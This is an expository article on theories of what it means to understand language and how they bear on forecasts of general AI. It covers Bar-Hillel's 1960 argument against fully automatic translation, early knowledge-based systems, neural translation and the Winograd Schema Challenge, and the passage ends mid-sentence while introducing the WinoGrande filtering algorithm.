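# Theories of language understanding and forecasts of general AI

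## What it could mean to understand language, and how that enters a forecast

A forecast of general AI predicts when, if ever, machines will match people across most intellectual tasks. Since 1960, many of these forecasts have relied on a view of language. Some forecasters argue that machines cannot reach that level until they understand what people say. Others propose a test of understanding and treat passing it as the sign that general AI has arrived, and a few try to avoid the notion of understanding altogether. Philosophers, linguists and cognitive scientists disagree about what it means to understand language. Language models (programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text from what came before) have made that disagreement a practical one.

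Someone at a kitchen table says, "The red mug is leaking." A listener has to parse the sentence, connecting "red" to "mug" and recognizing that the mug is what is leaking. She can infer that there is liquid in the mug and that whatever is under it will soon be wet. She knows which of the four mugs on the table the speaker means. If she pictures the scene, she may notice that the puddle will reach the laptop first, though nobody mentioned a laptop. She will probably pick the mug up, because people seldom say such things only to inform.

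The abilities involved in understanding language mostly occur together in people, so everyday talk uses one word for all of them. This causes trouble when machines have some of the abilities but not others. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) describe a person with a heavy load who walks up to a door and calls out "Door!" Someone who answers "yes, it is" understands the word but misses the request, while someone who offers to carry the load misreads the request but still helps. Their paper, *The Singleton Fallacy*, separates structural understanding (using the word coherently with other words) from referential, social and performative understanding. The fallacy is to assume that these are one thing which a machine either has or lacks.

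### Five families of theory

On a truth-conditional theory, to know what a sentence means is to know what the world would have to be like for it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Theories of Meaning* (2010) uses the example "Amelia sings", which is true if and only if what "Amelia" refers to belongs to the set of things that sing. The theory is attractive because a speaker who knows what each word contributes, and how words combine, can work out sentences she has never met. A machine's ability to sort situations into those where a sentence is true and those where it is false, including for new combinations of familiar words, would be evidence that it understands language in this sense. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, report that a toy agent in a grid world interpreted each of six symbols accurately but failed on a held-out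 combination, even though combining its own readings of the parts would have given the right answer.

Conceptual role theorists hold that a word's meaning lies in its place in a web of inferences. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the example of a postage stamp. People would recognise kinds of stamp they had never considered, such as one made of glass, one too small to see, or a dab of pheromone used by intelligent ants, because they know that a stamp's role is to be paid for and attached to a letter so that the letter is delivered. If the theory is right, the evidence of meaning in a machine lies in how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can determine what a system means from its design or training data, which would rule out the quick argument that a program built to predict words cannot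 mean anything by them.

A third family of theories, which goes back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in the 1970s, concerns reference, the tie between a word and the thing it is about. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student, Luke, who has heard only one thing about the mathematician Peano, a false sentence crediting him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better. Ants that happen to trace the same letters in sand say nothing. Luke's words refer to Peano because he, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back, speaker by speaker, to Peano.

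So the evidence in a machine's case would be the history of its words, and its behaviour and internal workings need not matter. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) makes a similar point about Kripke's approach, that how a symbol interacts with the rest of a neural network does not settle what the symbol refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen think the text that goes into a language model has the right sort of history, though they don't claim to have a decisive argument that the model's own words refer. Reference may even require very little. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) includes an argument that even a program that just looks up which words followed the last few in its source text, and copies one of them, can produce a "Shakespeare" that refers to Shakespeare by inheritance. If so, we can infer almost nothing about what a machine will be able to do from knowing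 that its words refer.

Theorists of use, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, start from what people do with words and what their community treats as correct. The philosopher Robert Brandom belongs partly here and partly with conceptual role, because he starts from the difference between good and bad inferences and treats it as a difference between appropriate and inappropriate things to do. On this view, the evidence that a machine understands is how it behaves over time. One test is whether, after asserting that the mug is leaking and being shown a dry table, it withdraws the assertion and stops relying on it. Quigley and Maynard suggest scoring this kind of competence by the expected cost of repairing misunderstandings, and concede that measurement is less settled here than elsewhere.

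The last family comes from psychology. Readers build a situation model, a mental representation of the people, places, causes and events that a text describes. Some psychologists add that building one involves simulation, in which readers partly re-run what it is like to see and handle the things described. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, take a broader view, in which humanlike understanding rests on internal models of categories, situations and events. These models include causal knowledge and let people predict, explain and ask what would have happened otherwise. One could test a machine for such a model by asking what would change if the mug stood in the sink, but a right answer is weak evidence, since memorised text or a surface cue might produce it. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and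 colleagues (2026), ranks two other kinds of evidence higher. Finding a state inside the machine that encodes the situation is stronger evidence, and altering that state and seeing the answers change to match is stronger still.

### What an adequate theory would have to deliver

Philosophers distinguish a semantic theory, which pairs expressions with their meanings, from a metasemantic theory, which states the facts that give them those meanings. *Theories of Meaning* compares the first to describing a community's table manners and the second to explaining how any set of manners comes to govern a community. A theory of understanding has to go further and state what a system must have or do to grasp the meanings, including those of sentences nobody has uttered before. It should give sensible results for people, allowing that Luke can talk about Peano and that someone born blind can talk about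 red. It must also apply to a machine of unfamiliar design without relying on its author's intuition about the case. A forecaster also needs an account of how understanding affects what the machine can do, which philosophers have had little reason to supply.

No theory is generally accepted, partly because each family of theories has difficult cases that another handles well. Suppose that every animal with a heart (a "cordate") also has kidneys (making it a "renate"), and vice versa. The two words then refer to the same animals, but "all cordates are cordates" is trivial while "all cordates are renates" is informative, so meaning involves more than reference. Putnam's Twin Earth raises the opposite problem. It is an imaginary planet whose rivers contain a substance that behaves just like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows chemistry, speakers on the two planets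 draw all the same inferences from "water" but refer to different substances, so inferences alone do not determine reference. The problem for truth conditions is that "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is correct but doesn't explain what "snow is white" means. As for use, Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, considers a giant look-up table that stores a sensible reply to every possible input. The table would behave impeccably, but on his own view someone who merely blurts out the right answer has not understood.

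Defenders of a theory of understanding tend to repair it with ideas from its rivals. Piantadosi and Hill readmit reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and Mandelkern and Linzen allow that referring may require some ability to draw inferences. There is also a risk of choosing a theory because it gives the desired verdict. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) favours conceptual semantics as a basis for interpreting these systems because that approach loosens the tie between meanings and the outside world. A sceptic would say the whole question is whether the systems have that tie.

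Machines have made the problem worse, because tests that work reasonably well for people can fail for machines. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a benchmark in which the reader picks the statement that fits a short argument (for example, whether stealing a car is a felony, in an argument about felons' voting rights). BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human performance. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the correct choice. When they removed such cues from the dataset, BERT's performance fell to roughly random guessing. A person who does well on the original test has almost certainly followed the arguments, but BERT's score had depended on the cues.

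One response is to define understanding by the answers an agent gives, and to test much more thoroughly. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a mathematical definition of this kind, in which an agent understands a subject if it satisfactorily answers the questions within the subject's scope. Any interesting scope contains far too many questions to ask, so the tester has to sample them, and an answer with an explanation counts for more because it in effect answers many similar questions at once. The definition is precise, but someone who holds that meaning needs perception, or the right causal history, will reply that it defines something other than understanding.

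In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 480 researchers in natural language processing split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". They probably disagreed partly about models and partly about what the phrase means, but the survey cannot show how much of each. In 2026, Van Duijn and colleagues still called the field deeply divided and judged the philosophical dispute to be "partly a dispute about words".

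### How a language model learns

Engineers start with an enormous collection of text, including much of the web and many books, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that did come next. Suppose the text is "The red mug is leaking", and after the first four words the model gave "leaking" a probability of 0.01. The penalty, using natural logarithms, is about 4.6. If the probability had been 0.5, the penalty would have been about 0.7. The program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across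 the whole collection. To write, the finished model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

Sceptics emphasise that nothing in the training penalty concerns mugs. The usual reply is that good prediction may require more than it appears to. For example, a system that keeps track of something like the scene can more easily continue a text that goes "the mug was leaking, so she moved her…". Piantadosi and Hill argue that because human concepts produced the text, a learner might recover some of the structure of those concepts from it, as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. Examining actual models could show whether training finds such structure or a collection of shortcuts that predict nearly as well.

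According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, which is three to five orders of magnitude fewer than a large language model is trained on.

Predicting text is also only the first stage of training now. Developers then train many models on sample instructions, people's ratings of answers, images, and tasks whose outcome a program can check. They also wrap the model in code (a "harness") that lets it call other software and receive the results. Arguments about systems that learn from text alone therefore apply only partly to many current products.

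### Three kinds of grounding

Grounding is a connection between words and something outside language. Two of the best-known arguments against machine understanding are based on the lack of this connection. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols that mean nothing to him. Stevan Harnad argues that a learner cannot begin to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language. But people use "grounding" for at least three different connections.

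Sensory and motor grounding ties words to perception and action. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) asks his students what "red" means, and the question always stumps them. They answer that it is a colour, or mention wavelengths, but a small child can find the red things in a room without knowing either. The students know the word from having seen red things, and a definition does not convey that experience.

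Referential grounding is the connection between a word and what it refers to, like that between Luke's "Peano" and Peano, and it can exist without perception. In Putnam's example, many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech. When such a speaker points at an elm and calls it a beech, she says something false, so her word "beech" still refers to beeches. She defers to experts in her community who know the difference.

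Communicative grounding is what a speaker and a hearer build up together and take for granted. Xie and Alanwar cite experiments in which one person describes tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces, so that another can pick them out. The speaker first describes one figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and a few rounds later calls it "the ice skater". The short name works for that pair because of their earlier exchanges.

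A system can have one of these without the others. A kitchen robot might reliably find and lift the red mug but be unable to tell that "the usual one" means the red mug in this household. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a software agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback from the world on its use of "file" and "delete". But that feedback arrives mostly as more text, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers later train on the record. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether acting in this way alters how a model represents meaning. So a forecaster who writes that machines lack grounding should say which connection is missing.

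### The claim that language is "AI-complete"

Long before today's models, AI researchers suspected that nobody could solve language on its own. They called it an AI-complete problem, meaning one whose solution would also bring general AI. The term borrows from complexity theory, where a problem is complete for a class if one can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it, so that a fast method for that one problem yields fast methods for all.

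The argument for putting language in this category is roughly that a text can be about anything, and understanding it requires knowledge of its subject. Readers use what they know about courts to work out who "she" is in a report of a lawsuit, and what they know about liquids to see whether the mug endangers the laptop. No bounded stock of knowledge covers every text, so a machine that understood them all would know and reason about as wide a range of things as a person does. This is plausible but unproven, because nobody has shown how to turn an arbitrary intellectual task into a reading problem and then turn the answer back into the finished task.

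Suppose that machines read and write as well as most people do, and that experts still dispute whether general AI exists. Someone who believed that language was AI-complete would have to revise her view. She could drop that claim and treat language as an interface to general intelligence rather than its source; Xie and Alanwar note that researchers argue for both positions. They also cite people with severe aphasia, who lose language but can still do arithmetic and reason about other minds. This is evidence of thought without language, but a counterexample to AI-completeness would have to be mastery of language without general thought.

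Alternatively, she could deny that the machines have mastered language. Mitchell and Krakauer distinguish formal competence, the ability to produce fluent, grammatical language, from functional competence, the ability to use language robustly in the world. In 2022 they credited the models with only formal competence. This reply may be too hard to refute. If failure at any task shows that the machine didn't understand the words for it, then language is AI-complete by definition and the claim predicts nothing.

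Or she could say that general AI is here and that the remaining dispute is about the label. Definitions vary widely. Some people mean a system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, and others mean one that can do most paid work. Others ask whether the system can learn an unfamiliar job with as little practice as a person needs. Only some definitions include physical skill. Forecasting questions often use a fixed list of tests, which makes them easy to resolve but narrower than their titles. A program that drafts contracts like a good lawyer but cannot clear a table meets some of these definitions and fails others, so two forecasters can agree on the facts and still give very different dates.

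### Three routes from theory to forecast

A forecaster can use a theory of understanding to argue that general AI needs some ingredient, that present machines lack it, and that nobody knows how to supply it. In an essay that Mitchell and Krakauer quote, Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun wrote that a machine trained only on language would not come close to human thought, even if the training went on "until the heat death of the universe". The forecaster needs a reason to think the ingredient is necessary. Pointing out that nobody has a theory of the ingredient is not enough, since engineers sometimes build things they cannot explain.

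A theory of understanding can also supply a test for whether general AI has arrived. The forecaster names a task that, according to the theory, only a system that understands language could do, and waits for a machine to do it. The forecast is then only as reliable as the claim that a system without understanding couldn't do the task. BERT's score on the argument test is an example of how such a test can go wrong.

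A forecast can also treat understanding as a quantity, and extrapolate from past progress to estimate how much difficulty remains. Moore's paper shows how much this estimate depends on the theory of understanding. If understanding is a mapping from words to meanings that only humans have access to, no amount of scaling will achieve it. If it is reliable behaviour, enough data and parameters should close the gap. Moore himself holds that understanding requires internal representations similar enough to a person's, and he expected scaling to narrow the gap, at a cost that might be prohibitive. Extrapolating from PaLM, a 2022 Google model, he estimated that perfect scores on a range of English language tasks would take about a hundred times the computation and cost a billion dollars, compared with ten million for PaLM. He thought this infeasible, but that was a judgement about budgets more than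 about meaning, and budgets change quickly. He also pointed out that the tasks left out much of what he thought human understanding involves, such as physics and the passage of time, and that adding other kinds of data would make the cost rise faster, though he did not know by how much.

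## Bar-Hillel's 1960 case against fully automatic translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, began working on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1951. By his own account, he was probably the only person in the world giving it more than half his time in mid-1952. By the end of 1958 he estimated that the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full time, at a cost of about three million dollars that year. Many of them thought a working system was close. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) told them that their goal was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

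The goal Bar-Hillel criticized was machine translation without human help, at the quality of an average qualified translator. He did not object to rougher output, which he thought good enough for many purposes, or to machines that produced drafts for a human "post-editor" to correct.

### The box and the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) bases his argument on a story of four short sentences. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen", and the story ends with John very happy. Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. French has different words for these, so a translator into French has to choose between them. English readers take "pen" to mean the playpen without noticing the ambiguity.

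Grammar doesn't show which meaning of "pen" is intended, because both are nouns that fit after "in the". In 1960, many people hoped that the surrounding words would. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had suggested that anyone who can see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word can work out what it means. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, for whom the author was writing, and that Weaver had extended it to computers without an argument. A machine could have the whole book in memory and still be unable to choose the right meaning, because authors seldom mention that playpens are bigger than toy boxes and fountain pens are smaller, which readers already know.

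He added a pair of sentences to show how relying on neighbouring words can produce a wrong translation. A program that chooses the French "plume" (a writing pen) whenever "inkstand" is nearby will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen", which contains the same words.

Bar-Hillel noted that the reader's conclusion isn't certain, because the story might be part of a fairy tale or a dream, where the box could be inside a writing pen. So the knowledge he had in mind includes a sense of when ordinary facts apply.

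### Two claims, one much better supported

When Bar-Hillel presented this argument to colleagues, they first asked why one couldn't just give the machine the knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and called the idea "utterly chimerical".

Bar-Hillel's pen story strongly supports his claim that translating as well as a person sometimes requires knowledge of the world that the text does not contain. He gave much weaker support for his second claim, that nobody could give a machine that knowledge. He pointed out that someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever, so no list could hold all of that knowledge. But he immediately granted that a machine might infer such facts instead of storing them. He said nobody had made a serious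 proposal for getting a machine to draw the inferences a person would draw, when a person would draw them. That was a fair description of research in 1960, but it doesn't justify his statement that no "existing or imaginable" program could work out the meaning of "pen", and he gave no further argument for the stronger wording.

The story also doesn't fully support his conclusion about quality. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. He thought this didn't matter, because even occasional cases would force a translation service to employ a post-editor. But elsewhere in the survey he said he was comparing the machine's average quality with that of a human translator, who also makes mistakes. By that standard, a machine could mistranslate "pen" in every such sentence and still match a person by making fewer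 errors in other sentences.

Bar-Hillel's more practical reason for pessimism was that early progress makes the remaining work look smaller than it is. Suppose a program reduces the possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty. The sentence may still have four unresolved words with three candidate translations each (3⁴ = 81), and those are the difficult words. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and thought a few per cent would never be achieved.

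The obvious way to avoid writing an encyclopedia is to have the machine learn. In 1960 Bar-Hillel thought that a good translation program would have to learn in some sophisticated sense, but left open whether one could. In a lecture, Bar-Hillel (1962) concluded that learning machines would fail too. He argued that a well-known checkers program had improved only by re-ranking strategies its programmer had supplied, and that all attempts to formalise induction had failed. He credited children's ability to learn a language's grammar from a few hundred thousand utterances to a brain that evolution had specially prepared for language, and he advised forgetting about teaching computers to construct grammars until they could start out like a newborn.

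This last argument shows, at most, that an unprepared machine could not learn from as little language as a child hears. Bar-Hillel did not consider a machine trained on thousands of times more text than any person reads, an omission that is easier to see now.

### ALPAC and the money

In 1964 the American agencies funding this research, including the Department of Defense and the CIA, set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review it. ALPAC (1966) reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect". In a test it cited, people reading Russian physics documents in English were 21% slower with raw machine output than with a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Post-editing narrowed the gap but removed the savings. The Air Force was paying $36 per thousand Russian words for post-edited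 machine translation, against $33 for contract translators, who were in plentiful supply.

Bar-Hillel (1962) had already made a similar calculation for newspaper readers in *The Future of Machine Translation*. He worked out that if a hundred scientists each need six extra minutes to read a machine-translated page, the machine saves two hours of a translator's time but wastes ten hours of the scientists' time.

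The samples that ALPAC printed suggest that the systems of the day failed on much easier problems than Bar-Hillel's pen example. Where a Russian article on space biology mentioned cells of different tissues, the Air Force system produced "cages of different fabrics". Russian uses one word for "cell" and "cage" and another for "tissue" and "fabric", but Weaver's method should work here, since the surrounding words are all about biology.

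The committee said that machine translation was very unlikely to arrive soon, but did not call it impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the MIT project, as saying that the field had hit a "semantic barrier" and that adequate translation would have to wait until a machine could "understand" the text. Yngve more or less accepted Bar-Hillel's first claim but rejected the second, because he was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible and economical some day.

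According to Hutchins (1996), the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and convinced the public that it was hopeless. But the decline had begun earlier, and projects at Harvard, Michigan and the University of Washington had closed before the report came out. Others continued after it, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at Texas until 1975. Hutchins also thinks the government had spent closer to $12–13 million, not the $20 million the committee reported. A news report by Nelson (1967) found only a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation, though work continued in Canada, France and Germany (Hutchins, 2014). ALPAC had recommended continued support for computational linguistics as a science and for practical aids for translators.

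Bar-Hillel later shifted his objection from machines' lack of knowledge to the lack of an adequate theory. Bar-Hillel (1971) argued in *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation* that high-quality translation requires understanding, and that full understanding requires knowing who wrote the text, for whom, and what the writer expected those readers to know already. He thought nobody had an adequate theory of these matters or was likely to have one soon, so he called the ideal of matching a good human translator a dead end. (Ernest Davis made a comparable argument about meaning in 2019.) Bar-Hillel also conceded that he had used "high quality" in too absolute a sense, because a translation that satisfies one reader may be useless to another. The concession was sensible, but it makes his 1960 forecast harder to score.

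### Writing the knowledge down

Other researchers tried to supply the knowledge by hand, as Bar-Hillel's colleagues had suggested. Around 1970 Terry Winograd, at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that took typed English commands and moved coloured blocks with a simulated robot arm. *SHRDLU the Robot*, a web page that reprints part of a session, begins with a command to pick up a big red block. The program first moved a green cube off it. The user then told SHRDLU to find a block "taller than the one you are holding" and put it into the box.

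To carry this out, SHRDLU had to split the sentence into two orders, to find and to put. It kept a record of what the arm was doing, so it could identify "the one you are holding" as the red block. It could then search its list of blocks for a taller one. The word "it" could grammatically refer to either the block in the arm or the block SHRDLU had just found. SHRDLU chose the newly found block and stated this assumption in its reply. *Winograd's SHRDLU* notes that when the user asked for "the pyramid" and there were three on the table, the program did nothing and replied that it didn't understand which one the user meant.

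The heights are the sort of knowledge that Bar-Hillel's reader uses. A programmer could presumably have added a toy box, a fountain pen and a playpen, with their measurements, and SHRDLU could have worked out which pen might hold the box. But somebody would have had to foresee the question and enter the objects, and do the same for everything else anyone might write about. Lindes and Skiker (2025), in *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World*, judge that SHRDLU could not generalise to new environments or to ambiguous language. They are right about new environments but a little harsh about ambiguity, given how SHRDLU handled the pronoun "it".

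Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale tried larger units in the 1970s. A script lists the usual roles and events of a familiar situation in order. In a restaurant script, a customer enters, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Given a story in which John orders lobster, pays and leaves, a program with this script can answer that he ate lobster, even though that isn't in the story. But each script covered one kind of occasion, and the program had to pick the right one. In an often-told example, FRUMP, a program that skimmed news stories, processed a report that news about the Pope had shaken the world and filed it as an earthquake.

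Douglas Lenat's Cyc came closest to the universal encyclopedia. From 1984 Lenat's team wrote common-sense facts and rules in a formal logic, planning to continue until Cyc knew enough to learn the rest by reading. Over about four decades the project took more than a thousand person-years and accumulated tens of millions of assertions. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never began to teach itself as Lenat had hoped, and the leading translation systems do not rely on it. Its record supports Bar-Hillel's view, at least for encyclopedias that people have to write.

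### How a neural translator settles "pen"

Translation programs built from hand-written rules found users, mostly where the subject was narrow or readers would accept rough output. One of the four systems that ALPAC sampled was apparently a precursor of Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970. Better translation came from collecting statistics, an approach Bar-Hillel had specifically warned against. Around 1990, researchers at IBM used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, to estimate how words in one language correspond to words in the other. Neural networks replaced most statistical systems in the 2010s, and Google began its switch in 2016.

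A typical neural translator first turns each word of the story, or each fragment of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. At this stage "pen" gets the same vector whichever meaning the writer intended. The network then revises the vectors in a series of layers, using an operation called attention. To revise "pen", it computes a score *s* for each word in the text, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

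weight of word *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (sum of exp(*s*ₖ) over all words *k*)

Suppose, ignoring the other words, that "box" scores 2, "toy" scores 1 and "happy" scores 0. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network mixes information from the three words in these proportions and adds it to the vector for "pen". After several layers, the vector can reflect a pen that has a toy box in it. To choose the French word, the network assigns a probability to every candidate, and "parc" (playpen) should now come out above "stylo" (writing pen). The network also receives the position of each word, so it computes different vectors for "pen" in the two inkstand sentences, though they contain the same words.

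The scores depend on parameters that training has adjusted over millions of sentences paired with human translations. The translators knew how big playpens are and chose their words accordingly, so their choices reflect that knowledge. The network may have extracted something like relative size from those choices, or it may have learned only that toys and playpens go together. The French sentence would be the same in either case.

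Large language models, which learn to translate largely as a by-product of predicting text in many languages, now usually translate "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence as a playpen. This is weak evidence, because the sentence is famous and their training text probably includes his explanation of it. His fairy tale would make a better test. If the story first says that Little John is two centimetres tall and lives in a pencil case, his toy box may well be in a fountain pen. A reader who is keeping track of the situation will reconsider "pen", but a system that relies on the link between toys and playpens will still translate it as a playpen.

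Errors are most likely where a word's rarer meaning is the right one, or where a system translates a sentence without the earlier sentence that makes its meaning clear. They are also harder to spot than errors like "cages of different fabrics". Bar-Hillel warned in 1960 that smooth output with a few per cent of the sentences wrong would be more dangerous than clumsy output, because the reader would have so few clues that anything was wrong.

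Lindes and Skiker give an example from June 2025, though the task was to simplify English for a robot, not to translate it. Three people watched the same video of a simulated kitchen and wrote instructions for repeating what happened. One told the robot to turn to face the counter and then put the knife down "on the table"; the other two wrote that the knife went on the counter. ChatGPT turned the first version into short commands and kept "on the table". A faithful translator might have done the same, but the commands read as smoothly as the correct ones, and a robot following them could leave the knife in the wrong place.

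### What is left of the argument

Bar-Hillel's first claim has held up. Macklovitch (1995) concluded from the pen story that a translator needs knowledge from outside language, and neural translators do not contradict this, since training gives them some of that knowledge indirectly. The second claim, as he stated it, was wrong. Lindes and Skiker even propose using a language model as a robot's source of common-sense knowledge, with checks on its answers, much like what Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested.

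Bar-Hillel's forecast was good advice for a funding agency in 1960, and it stayed good for decades. His mistake was to treat the lack of a proposed solution as a permanent obstacle. Engineers eventually built translation programs that work without a theory of how people apply background knowledge to a text, and they still don't have such a theory.

This also counts against the stronger versions of the claim that language is AI-complete. Bar-Hillel listed intelligence among the prerequisites for good translation, yet the dedicated translation systems of the late 2010s produced usable translations of much ordinary prose and could do nothing else. A defender can reply that translating the last few per cent still requires general intelligence. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than the one Bar-Hillel's readers took from his work.

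For most sentences, engineers found a way around the problem as Bar-Hillel had framed it. Better translations alone won't show whether the systems also understand what they translate. It would help to know whether a network has an internal state that encodes the size of the pen, and whether changing that state changes the translation from "parc" to "stylo".

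## The Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of understanding

Bar-Hillel used a sentence with an ambiguous word to show what readers know about toy boxes and pens. About fifty years later, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed testing machines on similar sentences. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) offered this test as a replacement for the Turing test.

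Levesque and his colleagues did not define understanding. Like Alan Turing in 1950, they preferred asking whether a machine can do something that requires thought in people to arguing about whether it is really thinking. Turing proposed a typed conversation in which an interrogator tries to tell the machine from a person. Levesque and his colleagues thought this was a poor test. The machine has to lie, for example about its height or its parents. It can evade questions with jokes and changes of subject, and two judges reading the same transcript may disagree. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 30% of its judges that it was human, which, according to the website Commonsense Reasoning, drew more attention to alternatives such as Levesque's.

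### One changed word

The best-known item reads: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." When asked which is too big, readers answer "the trophy" without noticing that "it" could have meant the suitcase. Changing "big" to "small" makes the answer "the suitcase". Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. Winograd's thesis contains an earlier example, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", in which changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators.

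The second sentence of each pair is meant to defeat shortcuts. A program that has learned that a pronoun usually refers to the subject of the sentence will answer "the trophy" both times and be right once. The same is true of a program that relies on any other clue that stays the same when the word changes. The examiners use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a program will score about 50%, the same as guessing.

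The word that changes between the two versions of a sentence can give away the answer. Levesque and colleagues ruled out a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. They also ruled out a sentence about a racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so a program could match them and ignore the rest. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck solves the problem. Trophies and suitcases can both be big or small, so counting which words occur near "big" should not help. Levesque and colleagues called such items "Google-proof".

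This design is clever, but it rules out only simple shortcuts. People have written many sentences in which an object doesn't fit because it is too big or because its container is too small. A program that could learn patterns that long and complex might get both versions right. Levesque and colleagues thought the most likely way to succeed was to write common-sense knowledge in a formal language, as Lenat was doing with Cyc, though they acknowledged that statistical methods might work better.

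### From guessing to 90%

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of the schemas in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. The standard collection has 273 sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) includes an email that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent Davis in February 2011. Hofstadter predicted "a whole host of new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would solve the schemas without addressing the problem of understanding. Two months later, the researcher Ed Hovy told Leora Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the schemas.

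The only contest was held in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000 for a program that scored at least 90% and came close to human performance. Because schemas are hard to write, the first round used 60 ambiguous pronouns taken mostly from published books, such as the "it" in a sentence about a donkey that wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did". Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, who organised the contest, report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six systems. The best got 48% right, or 58% after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input files. Nobody qualified for the second round, which would have used real schemas. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, the same organisers report that they tested a larger pool of questions on 21 people, whose answers matched the intended ones 91% of the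 time.

Most contestants had written knowledge into their programs by hand, covering only what the published examples needed. A later logic-based program that took a similar approach solved 84% of the sentences when people analysed them and supplied the background facts, but fewer than half when software did the analysis.

Language models did better with a much simpler method. The researcher replaces "it" with each candidate and checks which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. Engineers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on solved examples. Kocijan and colleagues collected most of the scores below. The GPT-4 score comes from *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025). WinoGrande is a larger and supposedly harder set of similar questions.

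| Year | System | Original schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Custom language models, no fine-tuning | 63.7% | – |
| 2019 | GPT-2, no fine-tuning | 70.7% | – |
| 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on other pronoun problems | 72.5% | – |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, shown at most a few dozen examples | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | T5, fine-tuned on WinoGrande and other common-sense sets | – | 91.3% |
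| 2023 | GPT-4, shown a few examples | – | 87.5% |

Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and his team produced the 72.5% result in May 2019. By November a machine had passed 90%. In most studies, people score between 90% and 97% on Winograd-type questions, so the best machines were close to human level three years after the contest.

### How WinoGrande was made

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that the models were exploiting accidental patterns in a small, hand-written collection. They paid crowd workers to write new pairs, and gave each worker a randomly chosen how-to article to draw a word from, so that the topics would vary. This produced 77,000 questions, each of which three other workers checked. A question passed if most of them chose the intended answer, they agreed it was unambiguous, and the words near the pronoun were not enough to answer it.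 About 53,000 passed.

The researchers then filtered out patterns that people might not see, with an algorithm called AfLite:

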